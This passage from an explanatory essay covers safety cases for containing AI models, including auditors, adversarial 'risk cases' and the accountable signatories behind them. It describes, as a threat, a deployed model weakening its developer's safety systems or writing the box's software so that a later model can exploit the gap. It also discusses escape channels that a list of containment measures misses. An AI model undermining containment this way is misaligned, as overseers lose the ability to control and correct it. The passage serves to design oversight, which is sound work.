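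They also described a less obvious way for a claim to expire. A model already in use could weaken the company's safety systems, deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Retesting the later model in a clean laboratory wouldn't reveal this. Someone would have to inspect the real box again, particularly if an earlier model had helped write the box's software.

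Withdrawing a claim doesn't undo what happened while it was in force. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* raises the problem of code that has already gone into the products of RobotCorp, the fictional robotics company. Switching off the agent wouldn't remove the code it wrote from robots working beside people.

### Who should check?

Developers know their systems best, but they also want to release them. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent auditors monitor whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. They also propose that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, so that whoever decides hears both sides, as in a trial. A risk case suits a box well because the usual mistake is to leave a channel out of the list of ways the system could get out, and someone hired to find a missing channel has more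 reason to look for it than the person who wrote the list.

Outsiders need access to do this. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had little contact with the company and no description of the full system or of where staff would use it. They also couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release the model. An auditor of the sample claim would need the network settings, the alarm records and permission to test the box, and should also confirm that each control already exists. CoSAI noted that leading developers still listed several of the controls it recommends as future work. Anthropic's list, for example, included limits on which internet addresses agents can reach.

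The person who signs the claim has to understand it too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* proposes that decision-makers record what they do and don't understand in a form others can test. For the sample claim, an examiner might ask the signatory what the model could do if the network filter failed overnight, and who would stop the model.

No outside auditor can be present before each of 1,000 runs, so the live check has to be automatic. But the claim should still name one person responsible for it, to avoid the kind of misunderstanding behind Anthropic's four incidents. That person should preferably be someone who won't miss a deadline if the run doesn't start.
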